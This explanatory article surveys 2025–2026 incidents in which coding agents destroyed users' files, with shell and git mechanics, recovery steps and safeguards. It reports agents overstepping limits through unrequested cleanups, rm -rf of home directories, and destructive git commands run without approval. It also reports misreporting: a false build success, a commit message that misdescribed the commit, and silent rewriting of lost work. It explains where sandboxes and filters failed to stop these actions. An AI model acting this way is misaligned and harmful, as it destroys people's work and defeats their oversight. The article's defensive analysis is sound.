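| `move notes.md ..\archive` | a file with the contents of `notes.md` | none of the three |

The first command only renames a file to `archive`. Each later command replaces `archive` with the next file, so 49 of 50 files would be lost. Only the last file moved survives, under a name with no extension that the developer may not recognise.

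On Windows, `move` in `cmd.exe` prompts by default before replacing a file, but one commenter noted that it doesn't when run from a batch file (a script of saved commands), and suggested that an agent's commands might go through one. PowerShell's version does not replace an existing file unless the command includes `-Force`. On Linux and macOS, `mv` normally replaces the file without prompting. It fails when given several files and a destination that is not a folder, so `mv * ../archive` is safe here, but a loop that runs `mv` once per file is not. Agents often write such loops, for example to rename files as they move them.

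Adding a slash to the end of the destination prevents the accident. When a commenter ran `move 1 ..\1\` on Windows and the folder didn't exist, Windows reported that it could not find the path and left the file where it was. Linux's `mv` also fails if the destination ends in a slash and the folder is missing. Its `-n` option never replaces an existing file, and `--backup` keeps the old one under another name. A script can also join the folder creation and the move with `&&`, as in `mkdir ../archive && mv app.py ../archive/`, so that the move runs only if `mkdir` succeeds.

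People made this sort of mistake long before coding agents. A Slashdot reader gave the example of a script that tries to enter a folder, ignores the error when the folder doesn't exist, and then deletes everything in the folder it started in.

### What a commit would have changed

In the example, `archive` ends up with the contents of `notes.md`, so the one file that git had never stored happens to survive. Git can restore `app.py` and the old version of `report.py` from the last commit, but the developer's two hours of rewriting are lost. If the agent had moved `notes.md` first, the notes would have been lost too.

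The replaced files don't go to the Recycle Bin. Recovery software is somewhat more likely to restore them than after an ordinary overwrite, because a move within one drive renames files without writing over the contents of the files they replace. The chances are still poor on a solid-state drive.

If the developer had committed or staged all three files just before the request, `git restore .` would have brought all of them back, including the rewritten `report.py`.

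It is unclear whether Gupta's folder was a git repository, whether he had another copy of the files, or whether he had turned on Gemini CLI's checkpoint feature, which can save copies of files before the agent edits them. Neither WinBuzzer nor Slashdot mentions a repository or another copy, and several commenters assumed he had neither. *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025), Creative Collaboration's copy of Mashable's story, describes the code as purely experimental, so not much was at stake.

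A commit would have helped him even though the files still existed. When the folder looked empty, he could have run `git restore .` to get them back without knowing that the originals were in `C:\`. `move *` would have left the `.git` folder in place, but the agent then moved the subfolders one by one and might have moved `.git` too. Unless he had pushed them, the only copy of the commits would then have been in `C:\` too.

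Two other users in the Hacker News thread described Claude deleting code they wanted to keep. One had given it a list of tasks, and Claude started on one already marked as done, first deleting every file in the folder that held the finished work. The user called this no big deal because they always commit before each prompt. The other said that Claude had removed everything they had built together over several hours and gone back to the example they had started from. That user had no proper backup and lost the work.

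## Claude Code and Codex, December 2025 to August 2026: deleted home directories

Between December 2025 and August 2026, several people reported losing all or most of a home directory to Claude Code or Codex. For the Hacker News user who commits before every prompt, a deleted folder was a minor problem because the `.git` folder was still there. Committing often helps much less when a command deletes the whole home directory, because most developers keep all their projects there and the local commits are deleted too.

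### The tilde in the December command

In a Reddit post of 8 December 2025, a Mac user described asking Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository. According to *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of the post, the agent ran this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three names look like folders in the repository, and the user may well have wanted them gone. `~/` is the home directory.

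The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, splits the line into words at the spaces before it starts `rm`. If a word begins with an unquoted `~`, followed by a slash or by nothing, the shell replaces the tilde with the path of the home directory, which is stored in the variable `HOME`. For a user called `sam`, `rm` therefore receives `tests/`, `patches/`, `plan/` and `/Users/sam/`. `rm` won't delete a few folders, such as the root folder `/`, but the home directory isn't one of them.

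The shell expands a tilde to the home directory only at the start of a word, and the space before the tilde put it there. Without the space, `plan/~/` would have meant a folder named `~` inside `plan`.

The command would have deleted the same files without the "trailing slash" that Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for coding agents, blames in its article on the case. The article itself describes an example from November 2025, in which Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When it later tried to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced the tilde with the path to the real home directory. `rm -rf ./~` would have been safe, because the shell only expands a tilde that comes first.

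Nobody knows why the model added `~/` in December. Docker guesses that it interpreted "clean up" to include the home directory, added `~/` as harmless filler, or copied a pattern from its training data. Another possibility, suggested by the November case, is that the old repository also contained a folder named `~`. A listing that marks folders with a slash would have shown it as `~/`, next to `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`, and the model could have copied all four names into the command. Nothing in the post confirms this.

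Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, publicized the case by quoting Claude's diagnosis. The user had shown Claude the log, and Claude pointed out the tilde and listed what the command would have deleted, including the desktop, documents, saved passwords and Claude Code's own credentials. The final error in the log was that the current working directory no longer existed. The repository must therefore have been inside the home directory, and because `rm` can remove a folder only after emptying it, the repository's `.git` folder was gone as well.

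The user wrote "So much work lost" and asked whether the deletion was reversible, but didn't mention a backup or a remote repository. Docker says recovery was impossible because the solid-state drive had already erased the freed blocks. That is plausible on a recent Mac, but the user didn't report it. Docker also lists "git history for any uncommitted work" among the losses, but uncommitted work has no git history.

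Docker devotes much of its article to `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, an option that stops Claude Code from asking before each command. The December user didn't say whether they had turned it on. A permission prompt might not have saved their files, because it would have shown three reasonable folder names followed by two easily missed characters. In October 2025, Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had deleted all his own files on an Ubuntu system, and he had not used the option.

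### A temporary home directory in Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in early July 2026, and users of its flagship version, Sol, soon reported deleted files. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes two cases on developers' own machines. In one, Matt Shumer, a technology investor, said he lost almost all the files on his Mac, and his screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, offered to help. Ticong doesn't mention a backup or say whether Shumer recovered any files.

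Joey Kudish, a developer, said the agent finished the task correctly and then began a cleanup that nobody had asked for. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish restored them from backups. He is the only person in these episodes known to have had a conventional backup.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained the deletions in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 July. He wrote that they most commonly happened when the user had turned on full-access mode without the sandbox or auto review running. The sandbox restricts which files a command can change, and auto review is an automatic check that can reject risky actions. The model would try to override `HOME` to define a temporary directory, then make "an honest mistake" and delete `$HOME` instead.

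Overriding `HOME` is a common way of testing software. Many programs use the variable to find the user's settings, so a developer can protect the real ones by pointing `HOME` at an empty folder during the test. The danger comes when it is time to delete that folder. Sottiaux didn't give the actual commands, but two lines are enough to produce the accident:

```
HOME=/tmp/test-home npm test
rm -rf "$HOME"
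```

The first line runs a project's tests with a temporary home directory. An assignment in front of a command applies only to that command, so by the second line `HOME` again contains `/Users/sam`. The double quotes would have stopped the shell from expanding a tilde, but they don't stop it from expanding `$HOME`.

A variant with `export HOME=/tmp/test-home` changes the variable for the rest of the shell's life, and then the deletion is correct. But if the harness starts a new shell for each command, the change disappears in between, and the same `rm` deletes the real home directory. It is safer to give the temporary folder a name of its own:

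```
test_home=$(mktemp -d)
HOME="$test_home" npm test
rm -rf "$test_home"
```

Here `mktemp -d` creates an empty folder and prints its path. If `test_home` has lost its value by the last line, `rm` receives an empty name and deletes nothing. `HOME` is dangerous because it goes back to the user's real home folder, which `rm` would then delete.

Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* connects this explanation to Shumer's loss, and the explanation fits his account. It fits Kudish's account less well, because he blamed a bad path given to a subagent. Sottiaux claimed only to describe the most common pattern.

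### What the sandbox would have prevented

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox rather than with full access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which typically limits changes to the current workspace, and a separate policy sets when the agent must ask for approval. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes the sandbox at greater length.

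Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that the sandbox would have blocked the deletion of a home directory. It would have saved most of the files, but such a sandbox blocks individual changes rather than the `rm` command as a whole. After each refusal, `rm -rf` goes on to the next file, and if the project is under the home directory, `rm` will eventually reach a folder where it is allowed to delete files. The developer would keep their photos and other projects but could still lose uncommitted work in the open project.

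Vaughan also writes that none of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened with the sandbox or approvals on. That may be right for the July reports. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Mac user reports that their Documents folder was emptied even though the sandbox was on and the agent had to ask for approval. However, the session log contained no command that would explain the loss, and the Trash had changed five seconds before the first session began. The user suspected the Codex app's setup process rather than the model. They had no Time Machine backup or local snapshots.

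These posts can't show how common such deletions are. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes Sottiaux as saying that they happen "extremely rarely", but he gave no rate. Several commenters found this hard to believe, and one pointed out that most people who lose files never post about it. That's a fair point, but it doesn't show that the deletions are frequent. As an invented example, suppose ten people posted about losses in a month with 10 million sessions. If everyone affected had posted, the rate would be one in a million. If only one in fifty had, it would be one in 20,000. In a statement on X, "extremely rarely" could describe either rate, and only OpenAI has the number of sessions.

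### OpenAI's changes to Codex

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI believes the deletions should not happen even in the unprotected full-access mode. Ticong notes that OpenAI's tests before release had found GPT-5.6 slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected data alone. In July, Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more encouragement to use the safer modes, extra safeguards in the harness and a detailed post-mortem within days.

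On 16 July, according to Vaughan, version 0.144.5 of Codex CLI began recognising more ways of writing a forced `rm`, such as `rm -f -r`. He argues that this filter would have been enough to prevent the reported losses, and that earlier versions already covered `rm -rf`. But Shumer's screenshot shows an `rm -rf` running, so the earlier filter evidently didn't stop it.

A filter that checks only the text of a command can't tell whether `rm -rf "$HOME"` is safe to run. The command is correct when `HOME` contains the path of a temporary folder, but disastrous when it contains `/Users/sam`. To tell these cases apart, the harness has to work out which folder the command will delete.

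By August, OpenAI had apparently done something like this. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a consultancy's summary of later reporting by The Decoder, states that Codex now checks the target of every deletion before carrying it out. OpenAI also closed a way for users to turn on full access by accident. Shumer acknowledged using full access, but others who lost files may not have known it was on. This complicates the argument, popular among Slashdot's commenters, that anyone who lost files had deliberately accepted the risk.

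Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarises Sottiaux's later explanation, in which he again attributes the deletions to the reuse of variables like `HOME` in temporary cleanup commands. It lists three measures: an instruction not to reuse system variables, stricter automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and further training against destructive behaviour. The instruction addresses the cause most directly, since calling the temporary folder `test_home` prevents this confusion with the user's home directory. Neither summary reports how much rarer the deletions became.

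### A safeguard test with one variable too few

On 26 August 2026, Sebastien Guillemot lost a home directory of about 700 gigabytes while Claude was testing a script meant to prevent accidental deletions. He described the loss in a series of posts on X, collected as *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026).

Guillemot's agents kept leaving gigabytes of files in `/tmp`, the system's folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and delete that part when the agent had finished. The model wrote a script to detect which agents were still running. Guillemot found the script over-complicated, and the model responded by starting a critical review of its own design, which he hadn't asked for. The review set off a safety filter twice, and the harness switched first to Claude Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.

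Opus 4.8 wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, because symbolic links there pose a real danger. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file or folder, and a link in `/tmp` may point to something valuable elsewhere. `rm` normally deletes a link without touching what it points to. But if `link` points to a folder, `rm -rf link/*` deletes that folder's contents, because the shell follows the link when it works out what `*` matches. The model tested the script on the home directory to prove that the script would refuse to delete anything outside `/tmp`.

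Guillemot says the safeguard failed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that it worked. The test correctly identified `/tmp` itself and the home directory as dangerous targets, but its cleanup step then deleted the home directory because the script used the same variable name for the folder it was testing and the folder it was cleaning up.

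The following script is invented, but it has the same flaw. `may_delete` stands for the safeguard:

```
dir=$(mktemp -d)
for dir in /tmp "$HOME"; do
  may_delete "$dir" && echo "safeguard failed for $dir"
done
rm -rf "$dir"
```

The first line creates a scratch folder and stores its path in `dir`. The loop then sets `dir` to `/tmp` and then to the home directory, and tests the safeguard on each. The safeguard correctly rejects both, so the script prints no failure. But a shell variable keeps its last value after a loop ends, so the final line, which should remove the scratch folder, deletes the home directory instead. That line calls `rm` directly, bypassing the safeguard.

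A second variable name would have prevented this, as it would have in the Codex example. Testing with a dummy folder instead of the real home directory would also have prevented it. The safeguard only has to compare paths, so it can be tested without putting the user's files at risk.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model probably contributed, since Fable 5 is better at coding and might have noticed the repeated name. That is possible, but nobody seems to have tested Fable on the same task, and Opus 4.8 itself spotted the problem with links. Opus 5, a stronger model than Opus 4.8, was involved in another loss that month. It mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

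### How Guillemot rebuilt his files

Guillemot interrupted the deletion, but too late to save much. By his account, only the unwanted files in `/tmp` and the logs of his AI sessions were left on the machine. A command aimed at the home directory would leave `/tmp` alone, because `/tmp` is outside it, but he found it ironic that this was the one thing the script couldn't delete. It is more surprising that the logs survived, because harnesses normally keep them in the home directory. Perhaps `rm` had not reached them when he stopped it.

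Many of his files were on GitHub. For the others, he used Codex to piece together copies and fragments that he says remained in git, Nix, the file system, session logs, `/tmp` and worktrees. Tom's Hardware reports that he had no daily backup but got most of his data back. It puts the work at stake at about a week, which is a better measure of the loss than 700 gigabytes because much of a developer's disk is usually downloaded packages and build products that anyone can fetch or generate again.

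Nix is a program for installing software and building projects. It keeps its files in `/nix/store`, outside the home directory. When a developer builds a local git project with Nix's newer "flake" format, Nix usually copies the project's source there first, including uncommitted edits to tracked files but not untracked files. For the weather program, a build at 2 p.m. would have saved the half-finished `report.py`, but not `notes.md` or `.env`. The copies last only until Nix deletes those it no longer needs. Guillemot doesn't say which files he found this way.

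An extra worktree outside the home directory can preserve files too, but not their earlier versions, which were in the deleted repository.

For recent work, the session logs are perhaps the most useful source, because the developer can replay the agent's edits from them. Suppose that the developer of the weather program and an agent were both working on `report.py` before the home directory disappeared, and that the log survived:

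| Time | Event | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | The agent reads the whole file | The full text |
| 1.20 | The agent rewrites one function | Old and new versions of the function |
| 1.40 | The developer rewrites the introduction by hand | Nothing |
| 2.00 | The agent changes the output format | Old and new versions of those lines |
| 2.10 | A command deletes the home directory | The command |

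Starting from the text at 1.00 and applying the edits from 1.20 and 2.00 recovers everything except the new introduction. This method works whether or not git was tracking the file. Even `.env` may be recoverable if the agent once printed it, although a log containing passwords is also a security problem.

The December user probably couldn't have done the same, because Claude's list of likely losses included `~/.claude`, where Claude Code normally keeps its session logs and credentials.

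### Pushed commits, and files that no remote has

A command like `git restore .` can destroy changes made since the developer last staged or committed, while deleting the home directory can destroy everything since the last push. If a developer commits every half hour but pushes only at the end of an eight-hour day, an average of 15 minutes of work is uncommitted and 4 hours is unpushed. Committing every 10 minutes would reduce the uncommitted work to 5 minutes but leave the unpushed work at 4 hours. Pushing after every half-hourly commit would make both averages 15 minutes.

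Local commits can disappear even when the home directory isn't involved. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a Claude Code cleanup destroyed a project's stored history.

Some developers put off pushing because they don't want colleagues to see unfinished work. A personal branch or a private remote solves that. Running `rm` locally can't delete commits on a server, but an agent with the developer's login can still run git commands that overwrite or delete branches there.

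Frequent pushing doesn't back up everything. A plain `git push` normally sends only the current branch, so the developer has to push an experiment on another local branch separately. It doesn't send stashes either, and in the weather project it would leave out the uncommitted edits, `notes.md` and `.env`.

A home directory also contains files that belong to no project, such as photos, documents, saved passwords and the keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. These need an ordinary backup outside the home directory, or a service that keeps deleted files for a while. According to Docker, venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer tasks, to tidy his wife's desktop in early 2026. The agent deleted 15 years of family photos without putting them in the Trash. He recovered them because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

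## Cursor, Codex and Antigravity, 2025 and 2026: uncommitted edits lost inside repositories

In most of the cases below, the project folder and its history survived, unlike in the deletions of home directories. The developers lost only their uncommitted changes, though for one Codex user that meant months of work.

These cases are users' own reports from the public forums of OpenAI, Google and Cursor. Cursor and Google's Antigravity are code editors with built-in agents. AI tools wrote parts of several reports, and company staff confirmed the cause in only some cases.

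### "Don't commit" and `git restore`

In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a Mac user had edited about ten tracked files, including `Biblio/ref.bib`, a reference list to which they had added several entries. They pasted the output of `git status` into the chat and told the agent not to commit some of the files. The agent ran `git restore` on those files, and the new entries disappeared. It could run commands automatically, so no confirmation prompt appeared. The user couldn't find the entries in git's history or Cursor's, and doesn't say how old they were.

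Cursor's staff confirmed that the agent had run the command and called this a known issue. They suggested turning off automatic commands, committing or stashing before any git task, and adding a written rule against destructive git commands, though they warned that a rule was no guarantee. Another forum user pointed out that the command had worked and doubted that this was a bug, but the original poster hadn't asked the agent to run it.

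Leaving an unstaged file out of a commit requires no command, but the pasted text probably contained one. Git's *Undoing Things* shows that `git status` prints a hint above the list of modified files to use `git restore <file>...` "to discard changes in working directory". Above the staged files it prints `git restore --staged <file>...`, which takes a file out of the next commit and leaves the edit on disk. The two commands differ only by `--staged`, so they are easier to confuse than the ones in git's hints before version 2.23, which were `git checkout --` for discarding changes and `git reset HEAD` for unstaging.

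The agent may also have treated a clean working tree as part of finishing the job. The table shows what it could have done with an unstaged edit to `ref.bib`.

| Action | In the next commit? | Edit still in the file? | Listed by `git status` afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | yes | yes |
| Commit the file | yes | yes | no |
| Stash the file | no | no, but git has a copy | no |
| `git restore` | no | no | no |

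Committing is the only way to clear the file from the list and keep the edit in place. If an agent is trying to empty the list, the instruction "don't commit this file" leaves only stashing or discarding the edit. Nobody has established which explanation is right for the bibliography file, but other users describe agents that cleared away edits to finish a git task.

In *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, a user of a May 2026 version of Cursor had about 20 changed files and asked for a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) with only the user interface changes. The agent made the pull request and deleted the other changes, which were about three quarters of the progress from that chat. When the user asked whether the wording of the request was to blame, Cursor's staff said it wasn't, and that the agent should have stashed the other changes or saved them on a backup branch.

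Part of their recovery advice was risky, though. They suggested finding an earlier entry in the reflog and running `git checkout <hash> -- .`. The reflog doesn't contain uncommitted edits, and this command replaces the files on disk with older versions, which destroys any uncommitted edits that have survived in them. They also suggested creating a branch from the old entry, which is safer. The user had already moved on to a different solution and didn't try to recover the work.

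An agent may also clear uncommitted changes because they block a push. Kunze (2026), in *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*, describes a user with little knowledge of git who asked Cursor to "git and sync" a PC and a remote machine. The remote machine refused the push because its working tree had uncommitted changes. The agent logged in and ran `git stash push -u`, which removed untracked credential files that an application needed to run. The push then succeeded. Cursor's staff said the files should still be in the stash and explained how to extract them.

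An agent may also treat edits it didn't make as something to clean up. According to *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a brief report from 2025, whenever the user changed a file while Codex CLI was working, Codex restored that file to the previous commit as "clean up". The user says this happened every time but includes no log. The laboratories' controlled tests, covered later, are better evidence of how often models do this.

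### Commands that the sandbox allows

According to the title of the bibliography report, the agent was running in a sandbox. The sandbox would have protected the rest of the disk, but not `ref.bib`.

In February 2026, a Cursor agent also ran `git reset` and `git checkout` without asking the user, according to *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*. The user had chosen "Auto-Run in Sandbox" mode and had left both commands off the list of those that could run without approval. Cursor's staff explained that this mode ignores the list and relies instead on the sandbox's limits on file and network access, and they admitted that the settings page was misleading. The user also complained that the latest version had removed a separate setting that made the agent ask before changing the repository.

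According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the recommended default since 29 May 2026 has been Auto-review, in which a small model checks riskier actions. The model doesn't check shell commands that run in the sandbox, though these can write to nearly any file in the project. Cursor's protection against automatic deletion covers `rm`, but it isn't clear whether it also covers `git restore`, which overwrites a file's contents without deleting the file.

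### Several subagents in one dirty working tree

In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, Prejsnar (2026) describes a loss in a Java price-checking program. He was using a version of Cursor built on 23 July 2026 and asked the agent to restructure an oversized part of the code in several steps, without stopping until it finished. The working tree already had "substantial" uncommitted changes, but he doesn't give their age or number of lines.

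The agent started several subagents at once in the same folder, and they overwrote each other's edits. The report doesn't explain how, but this can easily happen when programs rewrite whole files. Suppose two subagents read `report.py` at 2.00. One changes the heading and saves the file at 2.05. The other changes the totals and saves its own copy at 2.06, which still has the old heading, so the first change is lost. Neither subagent has run a destructive git command, and git has no copy of the 2.05 version.

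The later cleanup did more damage. Prejsnar writes that `git reset --hard` and something like `git clean` "were reported", so he may not have seen the commands himself. The agent seems to have run both, because a hard reset would explain the missing edits to tracked files but probably not the loss of instruction files for AI tools that he had never committed. The agent then started rewriting the lost work without telling him, using up time and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

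Cursor's staff accepted responsibility. Auto-Run had let the agent execute the commands without asking for approval, and nothing had stopped the subagents from editing the same files. The staff recommended checking Timeline, the editor's local file history, for the instruction files, and Windows' Previous Versions for anything `git clean` had deleted. Prejsnar had tried written project rules, and the staff agreed that rules alone can't block a command, so they suggested a hook, a script that runs before each shell command and can block it. It is unclear from the thread whether he recovered anything.

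They also advised giving each subagent its own working tree. But git creates a new working tree from a commit, so the tree normally doesn't include uncommitted changes. Prejsnar would have had to commit his earlier work first, or the subagents would have started from code that lacked it. That commit would also have protected most of the work from the reset.

### Months of work replaced by an old repository

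The largest reported loss is in *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a post from around September 2026. The user had spent almost a year on a personal project with thousands of lines of code. The public repository was months out of date, and the newest version existed only in a local folder.

After Codex completed a simple task, the user gave it a link to the repository. They said the code there was outdated and asked whether Codex could "update from that / use it". This could mean bringing the repository up to date or taking something from it. Codex copied the old code into the local folder, replacing the newer work. The user doesn't say which commands Codex ran.

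They tried the reflog, the stash, `git fsck`, the editor's history, Windows' previous versions and a search of the disk. None of these turned up anything useful, and there was no backup. They also stopped working on that part of the project to avoid making recovery harder.

It is unclear from the post whether the user had committed the newer work locally. If they hadn't, git had nothing to restore once the old files replaced the new ones, and a local commit would have been enough to recover the work. If they had, Codex may have replaced the `.git` folder as well, and the reflog they searched would then have begun with the fresh copy. To recover the work in that case, they would have needed to push it to a private repository or another branch beforehand.

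The user had not turned on full access. They had chosen "Approve for me" and expected it to stop an action this unsafe. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, "Approve for me" is another name for Auto-review and has the same workspace boundary as the mode in which Codex asks the user for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second agent reviews requests to cross that boundary, such as requests to use a blocked network connection or edit files outside the workspace. The second agent doesn't review actions that the sandbox already allows.

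Downloading the old repository may therefore have triggered a review, but fetching code from a link the user had supplied would have looked harmless. Overwriting project files inside the workspace normally needs no approval. OpenAI's reviewer is supposed to block destructive actions with a serious risk of irreversible damage, but it can block only actions that are sent to it for review.

The user asked OpenAI to check its logs and explain how this mode had allowed the replacement. OpenAI did not answer in the thread. Another forum user suggested giving agents a "diff budget", a maximum number of files they may change before they have to stop and ask. Such a limit, if the harness enforced it, would probably have stopped Codex early, because replacing a whole project changes most of its files.

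### The Python line that emptied its own files

An agent can also destroy uncommitted work with a small script that was only supposed to edit it. _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes asking Antigravity to restructure some firmware, the software built into a device. The agent ran a command equivalent to this one on about 54 C source and header files:

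```
open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
```

Here `transform` stands for whatever change the agent wanted to make. The line is meant to change the file's text and write the result back, but it empties the file before reading it. Python opens the file for writing before it works out what to write, and the mode `"w"` empties an existing file as soon as Python opens it.

| Order | What Python does | What the file contains |
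|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the file for writing | nothing |
| 2 | Opens it again and reads it | nothing, so the text is empty |
| 3 | Applies `transform` to the empty text | nothing |
| 4 | Writes the result | whatever `transform` made from empty text |

Many of the files ended up containing only a single newline character, as expected if `transform` ended each file with a newline, which code formatters often do. Reading an empty file isn't an error in Python, so a loop could go through all the files without a warning.

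Reading the file on an earlier line prevents this, but there is a second trap:

```
text = open(path, "r").read()
open(path, "w").write(transform(text))
```

Python still empties the file before it runs `transform`. If `transform` fails with an error, the file stays empty, and the only copy of the old text is in the memory of a program that is about to stop. It is safer to calculate the new text first:

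```
text = open(path, "r").read()
new_text = transform(text)
open(path, "w").write(new_text)
```

A crash or a full disk while the last line runs could still damage the file. _Z11 recommends writing to a temporary file and then moving it over the original in one step, so the old version stays intact until the new one is complete.

A similar line, `Path(path).write_text(transform(Path(path).read_text()))`, avoids the original mistake because Python reads and transforms the text before `write_text` opens the file. The same mistake is possible in a shell, where `sort names.txt > names.txt` empties `names.txt` because the shell opens it for writing before starting `sort`.

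_Z11 notes that Antigravity had reported a successful build, but that the build ran before the command and so couldn't have tested the emptied files. Clicking "Undo changes up to this point" had no visible effect and produced no error message. The post doesn't include the permission setting. Someone replying for Google couldn't reproduce the problem and asked for the prompt, the version, the operating system and any logs.

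### What repairing with git costs

_Z11 restored the repository from git and lost the uncommitted work. Git's diff had shown about 6,000 deleted lines, but git could restore those, because an ordinary diff compares the files on disk with the versions git has stored. The count left out the lines _Z11 had added since those versions, which disappeared from the diff when the script emptied the files. The post doesn't give the number or age of the lost lines.

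Before the repair, the script had already destroyed any uncommitted edits in the 54 files, and git could restore only the older versions of those files. Uncommitted edits in other files were still intact, but restoring the whole repository would have discarded them too.

In the weather project, suppose a similar script empties `app.py` but doesn't touch `report.py`, which the developer has been rewriting for two hours. `git restore .` would bring back `app.py` but erase the two hours of work. `git restore app.py` would repair the same damage and leave `report.py` unchanged. When dozens of files are affected, it is safer to run `git stash` and then recover the good edits with `git restore --source=stash@{0} report.py`.

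Agents also make this mistake when they try to undo their own work. In *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics*, a user quotes Antigravity's explanation of a `git checkout` that wiped uncommitted edits in three source files. The agent wrote that it was trying to undo its own bad code quickly and had marked the command as safe to run without approval. That motive is plausible, though a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, as it was in Gupta's case. Checking out a file removes the developer's uncommitted edits along with the agent's.

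The agent said it still had the exact differences from the conversation and offered to restore the code. The user's post doesn't say whether they accepted. The user in *Cursor has been reverting changes committed multiple times*, a report about a 2025 version of Cursor, thought they had committed and pushed their changes. Cursor had written a commit message listing more than a dozen changes, but the commit contained only two build files. The agent had also run `git restore`, and it told the user that this had destroyed uncommitted edits in six other files. The user easily restored those edits from the chat log. Running `git show --stat`, which lists the files in the latest commit, would have revealed the mismatch between the commit and its message.

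### A stash in the middle of a long session

On 28 March 2026, all the uncommitted changes from an evening's work disappeared from the working tree of a Cursor user on Linux. Razumovskiy (2026), in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, describes an agent session of about two and a half hours in which more than 25 files had changed. The thread's title says all the changes were lost, but they were in a stash, and the user recovered them.

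The stash contained changes to 45 files, with 641 lines added and 183 deleted. According to the reflog, the user had cloned the repository at 11.48 that morning and hadn't committed anything since, so some of the edits may have been older than the session. The next commit came at 23.23, a little over an hour after the stash.

The thread describes a stash and a reset, but a single `git stash` could have done both. An older version of git's manual (quoted in Gummerer, *Documentation/stash*) said that `git stash` saves the changes and then runs `git reset --hard`. Gummerer removed that sentence because users didn't need to know how the command worked internally. Git recorded the stash at 22.05.10 and the reset one second later, which is also consistent with a single command.

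The thread ends without identifying what ran the command. Razumovskiy first suspected Cursor's checkpoint system, but the company's staff said that checkpoints are separate from git and never use a stash. To test whether summarising a long chat caused the stash, he changed 13 files and filled the chat until Cursor summarised it, but no stash appeared. According to the logs, the agent was only reading and searching files at 22.05 and had not run any terminal commands or subagents. The staff thought that an internal Cursor operation was responsible and passed the evidence to their engineers. The permission setting may not have mattered, since those settings govern commands that the agent asks to run.

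The agent carried on without noticing that its earlier changes were gone. This is dangerous even when the stash is intact, because the agent may rewrite the same parts of the code, and restoring the stash then causes conflicts. Razumovskiy wrote a rule telling the agent to stop all work whenever `git stash list` shows any entries. Cursor's staff called the check a smart safeguard and also advised committing often during long sessions.

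By the time the staff asked to see the stash, someone had dropped it, but `git fsck` still found the commit. This is useful because agents sometimes drop stashes themselves. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, JenC reported losing an untracked file that had taken hours to write. The agent later wrote that the sandbox had interrupted `git stash -u` after git removed the file from the folder, and that the agent had then dropped the incomplete stash without looking inside. The agent called the loss irreversible, but the file may still have been in git's object store, as Razumovskiy's was. JenC instead recovered it by asking Cursor to replay the chat.

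## Claude Code, September 2026: 48,218 files deleted with the git history

In late September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. Unlike the commands that destroyed whole home directories, the agent's script had a reasonable target, an old test folder that the agent was supposed to replace. But the folder contained links to the live project, and the script followed them and deleted the project's files and stored git history.

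### The eleventh repair

The developer, whom the agent called Craig, had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. TechRadar reports that the agent was supposed to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the working files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. The last one involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

The project had a script for this, `build_mirror.py`, but it couldn't refresh an existing mirror, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror, which held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions (Windows links that look like folders), according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*. The script logged 55,550 deleted files, 48,218 more than the mirror's ordinary files, and Craig took those extra files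 to be live. The script deleted about 540 files a second and had already finished when the agent wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

TechRadar's two articles disagree about the 7,332 files. One says the script was supposed to delete them, and the other says they were "successfully copied" from the old mirror. The first is almost certainly right, because subtracting them from the 55,550 deleted files to get 48,218 only makes sense if they were among those deleted. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, also counts them as part of the old mirror.

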